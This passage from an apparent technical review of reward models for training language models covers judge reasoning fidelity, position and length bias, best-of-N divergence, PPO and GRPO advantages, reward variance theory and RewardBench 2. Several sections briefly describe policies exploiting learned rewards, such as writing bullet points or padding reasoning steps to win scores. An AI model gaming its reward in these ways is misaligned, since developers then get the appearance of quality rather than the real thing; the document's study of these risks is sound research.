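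There is less evidence for subjects without a checkable answer, where rubrics would be most useful. Huang and colleagues used rubric-guided automatic judging, verified by people, to build legal comparisons ranging from knowledge to writing. These comparisons test the judge, not a policy trained with it. Liu and colleagues also left training a policy with DeepSeek-GRM to future work. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) trains a policy for Indian languages against a judge of open-ended helpfulness. The policy also improved in knowledge and mathematics. However, the developers had compared the judge only with labels from other models, not with the preferences of people who speak those languages.

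### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The training methods above reward a correct verdict regardless of the reasons given for it. Lai and colleagues illustrate the risk with a user who froze during a presentation. One answer comforts the user and lists some advice, while the other explains the role of the amygdala and recommends practice. The judge correctly prefers the comforting answer, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write bullet points rather than to comfort users.

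Lai and colleagues compared two judges with almost equal accuracy: Qwen3-14B, a general model that they only prompted, and RRM-32B, a trained judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025). On HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons with experts' written reasons, Qwen3-14B chose the right answer in 74.1 per cent of pairs and RRM-32B in 74.7 per cent. They then trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, against each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent benchmarks while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

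#### Measuring the reasons

To find the difference, the researchers had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference judgement for every pair. On HelpSteer3 it merged the experts' reasons. On two other benchmarks, it was told only which answer had won and had to explain why. Gemini-3-Pro then identified the deciding factors in each reference and checked whether the judge had named them. Vague remarks, such as that one answer is "more detailed", did not count. This gives three measures:

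- Label accuracy is the share of pairs with the right verdict.
- Spurious correctness is the share of right verdicts whose reasons fail the check.
- The fidelity score is the share of all pairs with both the right verdict and sound reasons, so it equals label accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness).

On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave the right verdict 74.7 per cent of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1 per cent, but 59.0 per cent of RRM-32B's right verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40.0 per cent of Qwen3-14B's. The fidelity score, which is accuracy multiplied by the share of right verdicts with sound reasons, was 30.6 per cent for RRM-32B and 44.5 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

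The R-Align training method gives the judge a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and its reasons pass the check, and 0 otherwise. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, checks the reasons during training because Gemini-3-Pro would cost too much. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its label accuracy to 75.5 per cent, but also raised spurious correctness to 46.9 per cent. With R-Align, label accuracy was 76.3 per cent and spurious correctness was 29.2 per cent.

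#### Predicting the trained policy

Lai and colleagues trained a policy with each judge and averaged each policy's scores on eight benchmarks. The last two columns of the table split that average into two groups. The second-to-last column covers WildBench and Arena-Hard, which use language models as judges, as Lambert notes. The last column covers the other six benchmarks, one of which, MultiChallenge, also has a language-model judge. The untrained policy averaged 53.9 on all eight benchmarks, 49.7 on WildBench and Arena-Hard, and 55.3 on the other six.

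| Judge | Label accuracy (HelpSteer3) | Fidelity score (HelpSteer3) | Policy, all eight | WildBench and Arena-Hard | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 | 63.0 | 56.5 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 | 68.7 | 53.9 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 | 74.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 | 67.4 | 56.4 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 | 72.0 | 55.1 |
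| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 | 76.4 | 56.8 |

Across these six judges and RRM-32B, the fidelity score on HelpSteer3 correlated with the policy's average at r = 0.947, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Label accuracy correlated with it at only 0.366. The correlations were similar on the other two benchmarks, at 0.924 and 0.963 for fidelity and 0.382 and 0.220 for label accuracy.

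The contrast between fidelity and label accuracy depends heavily on RRM-32B, which had above-average label accuracy but produced a poor policy. Without it, the correlations calculated from the table are 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for label accuracy. RRM-32B is still a case where label accuracy did not predict a poor policy, but seven judges are too few to establish how large the difference between the correlations usually is.

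R-Align's gains are also concentrated on WildBench and Arena-Hard. On the other six benchmarks, the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter R-Align judge did slightly worse than the untrained policy. On MultiChallenge, R-Align scored lower than training on verdicts alone with the smaller judge (51.7 against 55.0) but higher with the larger one (55.7 against 51.7). The method may have made the policies better at conversation or only better at getting high scores from similar judges, and we can't tell which from these results. The evidence that the checker is reliable comes from 53 judgements that people also assessed, on which Gemini-3-Pro agreed with them well (an F1 of 0.90).

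Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* by comparing judges' reasons with those of human experts. They split experts' comments on HelpSteer3 pairs into separate points and measured how many appeared among a judge's top five reasons. One pair consisted of two sets of advertisements that were supposed to name a product called Tips and stay within 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the right set. o3's reasons included the missing name and the excess length and matched three of the four expert points, while o3-mini's reasons praised emojis and clear labels and matched none.

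The best of 19 models recovered only about 40 per cent of the experts' points. Some of the models' other reasons may have been valid even though the experts had not mentioned them. Rewarding judges for matching reasons as well as verdicts raised the recovered share from 25 to 37 per cent, and a policy trained with such a judge improved by 7 per cent on creative writing. Neither this measure nor the fidelity score can show that the written reasons caused the verdict, since a model could reach its verdict one way and justify it another.

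### Position, length and a judge's own text

Position bias means that a pairwise verdict changes when the two answers swap places. It cannot affect a judge that is given only one output at a time. The MT-Bench prompt includes an instruction to ignore the order, but Lambert gives no measurement of whether this works. Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders in the same training batch and introduced a reward given only when the judge is right in both. DeepSeek-GRM's developers shuffle the outputs before each judgement, so that the effects of order tend to cancel out.

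Whitehouse and colleagues tested their judges on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, and counted a pair only if the verdict was right in both orders. Always choosing the first answer would score 0, and guessing at random each time would score 25. Training raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 32.3 to 42.0 and that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 48.6 to 60.0. These gains combine better judgement with less position bias, so they do not isolate the effect of the remedy for that bias.

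The MT-Bench prompt also warns against favouring long answers. Lai and colleagues were stricter and gave the policy a reward of −1 whenever its answer was longer than the prepared one by more than a set limit, which fell from 60 per cent for short answers to 40 per cent for long ones. They applied this penalty in every run, so there is no run without it for comparison and its effect is unknown.

Controlling length can also do harm. In the Indian-language project, the trained policy put short factual answers into full sentences, adding a median of 9 to 17 tokens. The judge's input did not include the policy's hidden reasoning, so the length of that reasoning drifted. A length bonus reduced it to zero. A two-sided length target still shortened it by 60 per cent and lowered the policy's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points.

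A judge may also favour its own text. Malik and colleagues found a similar, slight preference in reward models for outputs from their own base model. R-Align's benchmark is open to this bias because Gemini-3-Pro wrote the references, checked the reasons and was one of the judges tested. Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest spurious correctness on HelpSteer3, at 5.6 per cent, compared with 11.7 per cent for the next best model. That may reflect real ability, but the human check cannot rule out bias because it covered only judgements by Qwen3-14B.

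The obvious remedy is to use a different model as the checker. Wang and colleagues replaced their checker, a Qwen model, with DeepSeek-R1 and got almost identical scores (R² = 0.983), so the scores barely depend on which of these two models is used. The checker only matches a judge's reasons to points written by people, which leaves less room for its own preferences. However, the comparison does not measure how much either model favours its own text.

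### The cost of writing

A generative reward model that writes 32 judgements of 500 tokens each for every answer must generate 16 million tokens to score 1,000 answers, whereas a conventional reward model scores them without writing any text. The gain from the extra judgements can be small. For the larger J1 judge, voting over 32 judgements raised accuracy on one benchmark from 69.6 to 70.4 per cent.

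DeepSeek-GRM's apparent gain is larger, from 67.9 with one sampled judgement to 71.0 with 32, but much of it only makes up for the randomness of sampling. The model scored 69.9 with a single judgement when it always chose the most probable next token. Training a separate reward model to score the judgements, and counting only the better half, raised the result to 72.8.

Limiting the length of judgements saves money but cuts some off before they reach a verdict. For this reason, the Indian-language judge's score on JudgeBench fell from 88.3 to 83.7 with a cap of 4,096 tokens. For systems that have to score many answers quickly, Liu and colleagues suggest in their survey using lightweight checks or a cascade that runs lighter ones first.

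## How the scores are used to select answers and train a policy

Reward scores from any kind of reward model have three main uses: choosing the answer a user sees, choosing examples for further training, and providing the reward in reinforcement learning. A small invented batch shows how these differ. A policy writes four outputs for each of two prompts. One prompt asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The other asks for the capital of Australia, and all four answers correctly say Canberra in slightly different words. A Bradley-Terry reward model scores them:

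| Prompt | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler letter | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.12 |
| Capital | 4.015 | 4.005 | 3.995 | 3.985 | 4.0 | 0.0112 |

### Best-of-N

Best-of-4 shows the user output 1 for each prompt. The policy's weights stay the same, but users now see a different distribution of outputs, and its divergence from the original has a simple formula. Suppose an output scores higher than a share u of everything the policy might write. It wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and it could be any of the N draws. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs. The average of log u is −1/N, so the result is:

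KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This formula gives a divergence of 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 8.01 for N = 8,192. It matches the divergences of 1.2 and 5.2 given earlier for the best of 8 and the best of 512 summaries.

The derivation assumes that the policy rarely produces the same output twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound in general. If a policy has two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large N is, but the formula gives 1.84 for N = 16 and keeps growing with N. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in a different way.

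Beirami and colleagues also show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With δ at one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 for N = 16, but for N = 8,192 the limit is 134, which is too large to be useful. The formula is safer for long letters than for one-word answers, because any particular long letter is usually less probable. They show that the selected output beats a single ordinary sample on the reward model's scores at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 80 per cent for N = 4.

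### Rejection sampling and fine-tuning

Best-of-N requires N outputs for every user request, whereas rejection sampling generates the extra outputs only during training. Developers generate several outputs per prompt, keep the highest-scoring ones and fine-tune the policy to imitate them, with the same loss as in instruction tuning. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-N outputs in this way. The best-of-N formula doesn't give the divergence of the fine-tuned policy, because the policy may imitate the examples imperfectly and its behaviour also changes on other prompts.

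In the example batch, developers who keep the best output for each prompt would train on one letter and one answer about Canberra. If they kept the four highest-scoring outputs in the whole batch, they would train on four near-identical answers about Canberra and no letter. Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero point across prompts, so the second method's choice of prompts is arbitrary. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that an answer is correct, so developers can use its scores to drop a prompt for which every answer is probably wrong.

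Fine-tuning on selected outputs ignores the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning also uses the low scores, by making those outputs less likely.

### The reinforcement learning objective

The usual objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an output from the policy π, r is the reward model's score, and π_ref is normally the instruction-tuned model. Both terms are averages over the training prompts. The coefficient λ controls how strongly divergence from π_ref is penalized. For a single output, the penalty is λ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π_ref. If letter 1 is now e¹⁰ times as probable as under π_ref and λ is 0.05, its reward falls from 2.5 to 2.0.

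The policy that maximises this objective gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ). Letter 1 scores 1.0 more than letter 2, so with λ = 0.5 the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of letter 1 over letter 2 by e², or about 7.4. With λ = 0.05, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the optimal policy. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving λ, so a value of λ can be interpreted only if the scale of the scores is known.

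In practice, developers stop training long before the policy reaches this optimum, so the speed of improvement matters as well.

### From a score to an advantage

Policy-gradient algorithms make each token of an output more or less likely, in proportion to its advantage. The advantage is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, and the algorithms differ in how they calculate the expected reward.

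Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, uses a value function and treats an end-of-answer score as a reward at the last token. In its simplest form, a token's advantage is the sum of all rewards from that token onwards, minus the value function's prediction at that point. Suppose the value function predicts 1.0 at the start of letter 1, 1.6 halfway through and 2.4 near the end. If the final score is 2.5, the advantages at these points are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.1. Most implementations reduce the noise in this estimate by blending it with one based on the value function's later predictions.

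Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no value function. It compares outputs to the same prompt:

advantage of output i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The four letters get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and every token in a letter gets that letter's advantage. A related method, RLOO, subtracts the average score of the other outputs from each output's score and does not divide by the standard deviation. It gives letter 1 an advantage of 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0.

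PPO and GRPO limit how far one batch can move the policy. Let ρ be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the output, and let A be the token's advantage. The algorithms maximise the smaller of ρA and A times ρ clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20 per cent does not increase the objective further.

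#### Scores for individual steps

A process reward model gives a reward at the end of each step. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the rewards still to come total 2.0 for tokens in the first step, 1.1 for the second and 0.3 for the third. PPO subtracts the value function's predictions from these totals. Adding a trivial step that scores 0.9 would raise the first total to 2.9, so these rewards encourage the kind of padding that Rahman and colleagues observed.

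Developers can also compare scores at each token position within a group of answers. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward each token with the log-probability that a second, frozen language model assigns to it, then normalise the rewards at each position across the group. This gives credit to individual tokens, although the fiftieth token of one answer may play a very different role from the fiftieth token of another.

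Two language-model judges preferred the trained policies to the untrained ones in 52.5 to 71.4 per cent of comparisons. In a separate test with one small policy, the best scoring model gave a win rate of 70.0 per cent, but a scoring model with random weights gave 55.8 per cent. Some of the improvement therefore did not depend on the scoring model's ability to identify good answers.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models often beat outcome reward models at selecting answers, but that the advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. They suggest that step scores are noisier and so easier for a policy to exploit.

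### Normalising the scores

Developers may normalise scores over the whole training set or within each prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They drew ten outputs for each of 500 prompts, calculated the mean and standard deviation of all 5,000 scores, and used these two numbers to shift and rescale every later score. This puts different reward models on the same scale but keeps the differences between prompts. In the example batch, the letters' scores would still be spread 100 times as widely as those of the answers about Canberra.

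GRPO removes that difference by normalising rewards within each prompt. The four answers about Canberra also get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the policy learns as strongly from a meaningless difference in wording as from the difference between a good letter and a bad one. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the error of GRPO's estimated update for a prompt and shows that this limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. The variance for the Canberra prompt is 10,000 times smaller than for the letter prompt, so the limit for the Canberra prompt is 10,000 times higher if everything else is equal.

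Dividing by the standard deviation can also help. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) analyses a simplified class of policies and describes the division as an adaptive step size. If an answer checker gives a reward of 1 or 0 and the policy succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the division makes the update ten times larger. Such an increase is justified for a rare correct answer, but usually not for a gap of 0.01 between two learned scores.

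If all the rewards in a group are equal, GRPO sets the advantages to zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. This happens often with an answer checker. For example, a policy that is right 90 per cent of the time gets all eight answers in a group right 43 per cent of the time. Learned scores almost never tie exactly, so GRPO also updates the policy on prompts where the differences are only noise. For this reason, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, removed the division by the standard deviation and subtracted only the mean.

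### Combining learned rewards with rules and penalties

The simplest way to combine rewards is to add them, but then the one with the larger range dominates. Suppose a developer adds a learned score for writing quality to a checker's reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a quality score of 2.5 gets 2.5, while a correct one with a score of 0.5 gets only 1.5. Multiplying the rewards instead gives 0 and 0.5, which ranks the correct answer higher. The developer would first have to convert the quality scores to a positive range, because a correct answer with a score of −0.5 would otherwise rank below every wrong one.

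Li and colleagues multiply each output's learned quality score by a measure of diversity, the share of other outputs in the group that differ from it in meaning. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way had a win rate of 55.2 per cent on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, compared with 48.7 per cent under ordinary GRPO. On another benchmark, the average number of distinct answers rose from 2.1 to 5.5. They also removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the multiplication may not account for the whole gain.

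Length and format penalties are usually subtracted from the score. A penalty of 0.001 for each token beyond 500 would take 0.5 points off a 1,000-token letter. This would lower letter 1's score to 2.0, still ahead of letter 2, but the same penalty would outweigh any difference in score between the answers about Canberra. The training algorithm itself can also favour length. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each output, so a bad output of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth as much correction per token as one of 100 tokens. Li and colleagues avoid this by averaging over all tokens in the group.

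Rewards in a batch can also come from different sources for different prompts, such as a checker for mathematics and a reward model for letter writing. Normalising rewards within each prompt puts both kinds on the same scale.

### Which tasks get a learned reward

Published training methods often use learned preference rewards and verifiable rewards for different purposes. Lambert associates preference rewards mainly with style and qualities that are hard to quantify, and verifiable rewards with performance on tasks that a program can check.

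In its 2025 report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek described training DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without prior instruction tuning. The rewards came from rules that checked for correct answers and the required format. The developers avoided neural reward models because a policy may exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes extra computing power and complicates the process. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, they kept rules for mathematics, code and logic but used learned reward models for general requests, where human preferences are harder to capture in a rule. They also rewarded the model for writing its reasoning in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance.

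Other developers have made similar choices. The Indian-language project used a learned judge for open-ended helpfulness. Li and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used a learned reward model for chat and creative writing and an automatic checker for mathematics. These examples come from teams that publish their methods, so they may not represent the industry.

### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin and colleagues asked which properties of a reward model make a policy improve quickly. They defined accuracy for a prompt as the share of output pairs that the reward model and the gold reward rank in the same order.

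Their second property, reward variance, is the variance of the scores over outputs that the policy is likely to write:

Var[r(x, y)] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

y and y′ are independent samples from the policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on how far apart they are. In the example batch, the variance is about 1.25 for the letter and 0.000125 for the capital.

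#### Why low variance slows learning

Without the KL penalty, the gradient of the objective for a prompt is the average of (score − mean score) × (the direction that makes the output more likely). If all likely outputs have nearly the same score, their terms are close to zero and the objective is almost flat around the current policy, even if an output the policy hardly ever writes would score very highly.

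Razin and colleagues prove that a small gradient does not grow quickly during training, because the higher derivatives shrink too. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power of −1/3. This holds for both the gold reward and the proxy. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the lower bound on training time becomes ten times larger.

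A second theorem states that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training is arbitrarily slow and a very inaccurate one with which it is much faster. With 1,000 possible answers, for example, the accurate reward model could rank them all correctly but give them nearly identical scores. The inaccurate one could give one good answer a score of 1 and rank the rest in reverse order, with scores near zero. It would be right about only the 999 pairs that include the good answer, or 0.2 per cent of all pairs. The policy would still move quickly towards the good answer, though how quickly depends on how likely that answer was at the start.

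The theorem shows only that, at almost any level of accuracy, there exist some reward models that train a policy quickly and others that train it slowly. A third theorem shows that the best choice of reward model can depend on the policy. A reward model that gives a high score to only one answer works well for a policy that sometimes produces that answer and poorly for a policy that almost never does.

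The proofs assume that training takes infinitely small steps and uses exact gradients, whereas real algorithms estimate gradients from samples. The second and third theorems also treat the policy as a table with a separate parameter for every possible output, so what is learned about one output doesn't carry over to similar ones. The fast results require a small enough λ. The first theorem covers ordinary language models, but its limit also depends on output length and on how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights.

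#### Experiments with one policy

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, using the reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of outputs from the policy and the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by dividing the gold reward by 1,000 on half of the prompts. They trained policies with RLOO for six epochs and repeated each run three times.

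| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

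The perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under learned rewards and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence.

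The low-variance model is an artificial case, since it gives almost no training signal on half of the prompts. GRPO would largely restore that signal by dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, but Razin and colleagues report this test only with RLOO. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not help, because it also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient. In preliminary tests, it did not change the pattern.

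They also measured how well reward variance predicted the increase in reward after one epoch. The last column averages variance with accuracy on both kinds of output. All figures are Pearson correlations (r).

| Experiment | Variance and proxy reward | Variance and gold reward | Variance with accuracy, and gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.892 |
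| Pythia-1B, different normalisation | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.808 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, instruction-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.286 |

Reward variance predicts well how fast the proxy reward rises. It correlated strongly with the gold reward only in the first experiment, and each correlation comes from at most seven reward models. Combining variance with accuracy predicted the gold reward better in every experiment, but only barely in the last one, where the reward models had similar variances.

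#### Experiments with several policies

In the other main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained three policies of about 1 billion parameters with four public reward models. The table shows how much the gold reward increased after two epochs.

| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
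| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward model did best for each policy, although for Pythia-1B the best model's lead was within the variation between runs. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and produced the largest rise in proxy reward for all three policies. But it was the least accurate on their outputs and never gave the best gold reward, so high variance does not make up for poor accuracy. The best choice does not always change with the policy, since GRM-Llama-3.2-3B did best for all three policies of about 3 billion parameters.

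By contrast, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, because only the order of the scores matters. A good best-of-N result is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is suitable for reinforcement learning. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports a case in which three reward models performed similarly in best-of-N selection, but two of them soon led to worse policies under PPO. The policy was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and a larger reward model served as the gold standard.

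The effect of a ranking error also depends on which output it concerns. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a policy can get stuck on mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time if their proxy reward is also mediocre. Scoring these outputs too low can speed up training by moving the policy away from them. Errors on outputs the policy almost never produces have little effect. Plain accuracy counts all these errors equally.

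## What held-out tests of a reward model can show

Most published tests of reward models report plain accuracy, because measuring it requires labelled outputs but no trained policy. How much an accuracy figure shows depends on how different the test data are from the training data and how similar they are to the outputs the reward model will later score.

### Levels of separation

Suppose labellers rank nine outputs for each prompt, which gives 36 pairs. If a developer shuffles the pairs from all prompts and sets aside a tenth for testing, almost every test output will also appear in the training pairs. If those pairs show that A beat B and B beat C, the reward model can predict that A beat C without having learned anything that applies to other prompts. Developers can prevent this by putting all of a prompt's pairs in either the training set or the test set.

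The table lists five levels of separation and, for each, the strongest of the four claims about a learned reward that it can support. Claim A is that the model predicts held-out labels, and claim B is that it correctly ranks the outputs of a given policy.

| What is new in the test | What a good result supports | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Claim A, for familiar prompts only | Whether the model has memorised outputs |
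| Prompts | Claim A, for the same labellers and kinds of task | Other people's preferences |
| Annotators | Claim A, for a wider group of people | Subjects outside the training data |
| Domains | Claim A, for the new subjects | The outputs of a particular policy |
| Outputs from the policy to be trained | Claim B, for that policy at that stage | The policy's outputs after training |

A held-out test can be separate from training in some respects but not others. For example, a developer might test on the policy's own outputs but reuse the training prompts and annotators. A report should therefore state whether the prompts, outputs and annotators each differ from those used in training.

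Accuracy tests cannot establish claim C, that optimising against the reward model improves a policy up to a stated KL budget, because that requires training the policy and judging the result. Establishing claim D, that the score can replace human judgement of the finished policy, requires comparing scores with people's judgements of that policy's outputs. Benchmarks can still help predict whether claim C holds, and several research teams have measured how well they do so.

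### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2, a benchmark built by Malik and colleagues, contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the reward model scores four outputs for each prompt and gets credit only if the one correct output scores highest. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent on a test that uses pairs of outputs.

| Domain | Prompts | What the correct output does | How the researchers checked the labels |
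|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program, then people |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the right answer | Majority vote of models, then people |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as a rubric requires | A language model with rubrics, then people |
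| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | People checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers | People |

About 70 per cent of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. The outputs come from 20 language models and some human writers. For precise instruction following, all four outputs to a prompt come from the same language model. Otherwise, a well-written answer that breaks the constraint might be compared with a poor one that obeys it, and it would be unclear which should score higher.

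The Ties domain tests for arbitrary preferences between equally good answers. Its score combines a check that every correct answer outscores every wrong one with a check that the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives red 3.0, green 2.6, blue 2.5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 1.0. It passes both checks, because the gap is 1.5 and the spread is 0.5. If red scored 6.0 instead, every correct answer would still outscore every wrong one, but the spread would be 3.5, which is larger than the gap. A policy trained on those scores would gain more from always answering "red" than from avoiding wrong answers.

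The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so a Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt. The highest score Malik and colleagues report is 84.1, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 98.4 on Focus but only 66.3 on precise instruction following. The Allen Institute for AI, where most of them work, also runs a public leaderboard in its *Reward Bench* collection on Hugging Face, so 84.1 may not be the current record.

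RewardBench 2 tests claim A on new prompts and across several subjects. It can't test claim B for a developer's own policy unless that policy supplied the outputs. A high rank on a benchmark also gives no evidence about qualities the benchmark leaves out. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) raises this point for social bias. Two of the five reward models it examines led the first RewardBench when they were released.

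### From benchmark score to policy

#### Selecting answers

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each select the best of 16 answers to each question in seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an instruction-tuned language model. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated with the average accuracy of the answers they selected (r = 0.87). Of the benchmark's domains, factuality was the most predictive, and mathematics was especially predictive of results on the mathematics and coding tests.

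The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. With stronger policies, more of the 16 answers were correct, so the choice of reward model mattered less and the downstream results stopped correlating with one another. The figure of 0.87 applies to a policy whose answers vary widely in quality.

#### Training a policy

They also used each of 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. In the table, "same lineage" means the developers built the reward model from the Tulu series, like the policy. "Matching prompts" means the reward model's training data included the collection the PPO prompts came from.

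| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, matching prompts, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Across the first row, benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points, but the trained policies performed almost equally well. (Malik and colleagues also give the top score in that row as 68.5.) A very low score did predict a poor policy, so the benchmark can identify a broken reward model, but it could not show which of the sound ones was best.

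The reward models from a different lineage had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selecting answers, but they barely improved the policy. Some comparisons changed only the starting model. Two reward models built from Tulu 3 8B SFT, with the same data and listed settings, scored 60.0 and 59.1 on the benchmark and produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3. One built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the same data and listed settings as those two, scored 69.4 but produced a policy that scored 56.4. Repeating the training with a weaker KL penalty did not close the gap.

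Both starting models come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in later training, so even fairly closely related models can be poorly matched. The experiments don't establish the cause. Accuracy doesn't measure reward variance, for example, which affects how quickly a policy learns. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model rather than download the finished reward model. That advice rests on tests with one policy of 8 billion parameters and only with reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy.

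### Three other tests of prediction

#### Preference Proxy Evaluations

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models with a two-part benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. The first part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Arena, who compared answers from 20 language models. The second contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 outputs from a single language model, so it tests claim B for the four models that produced the outputs. Results varied by subject. Athene-RM-70B, the reward model with the highest average, preferred the correct answer in 79 per cent of pairs on the MATH dataset but in only 59 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

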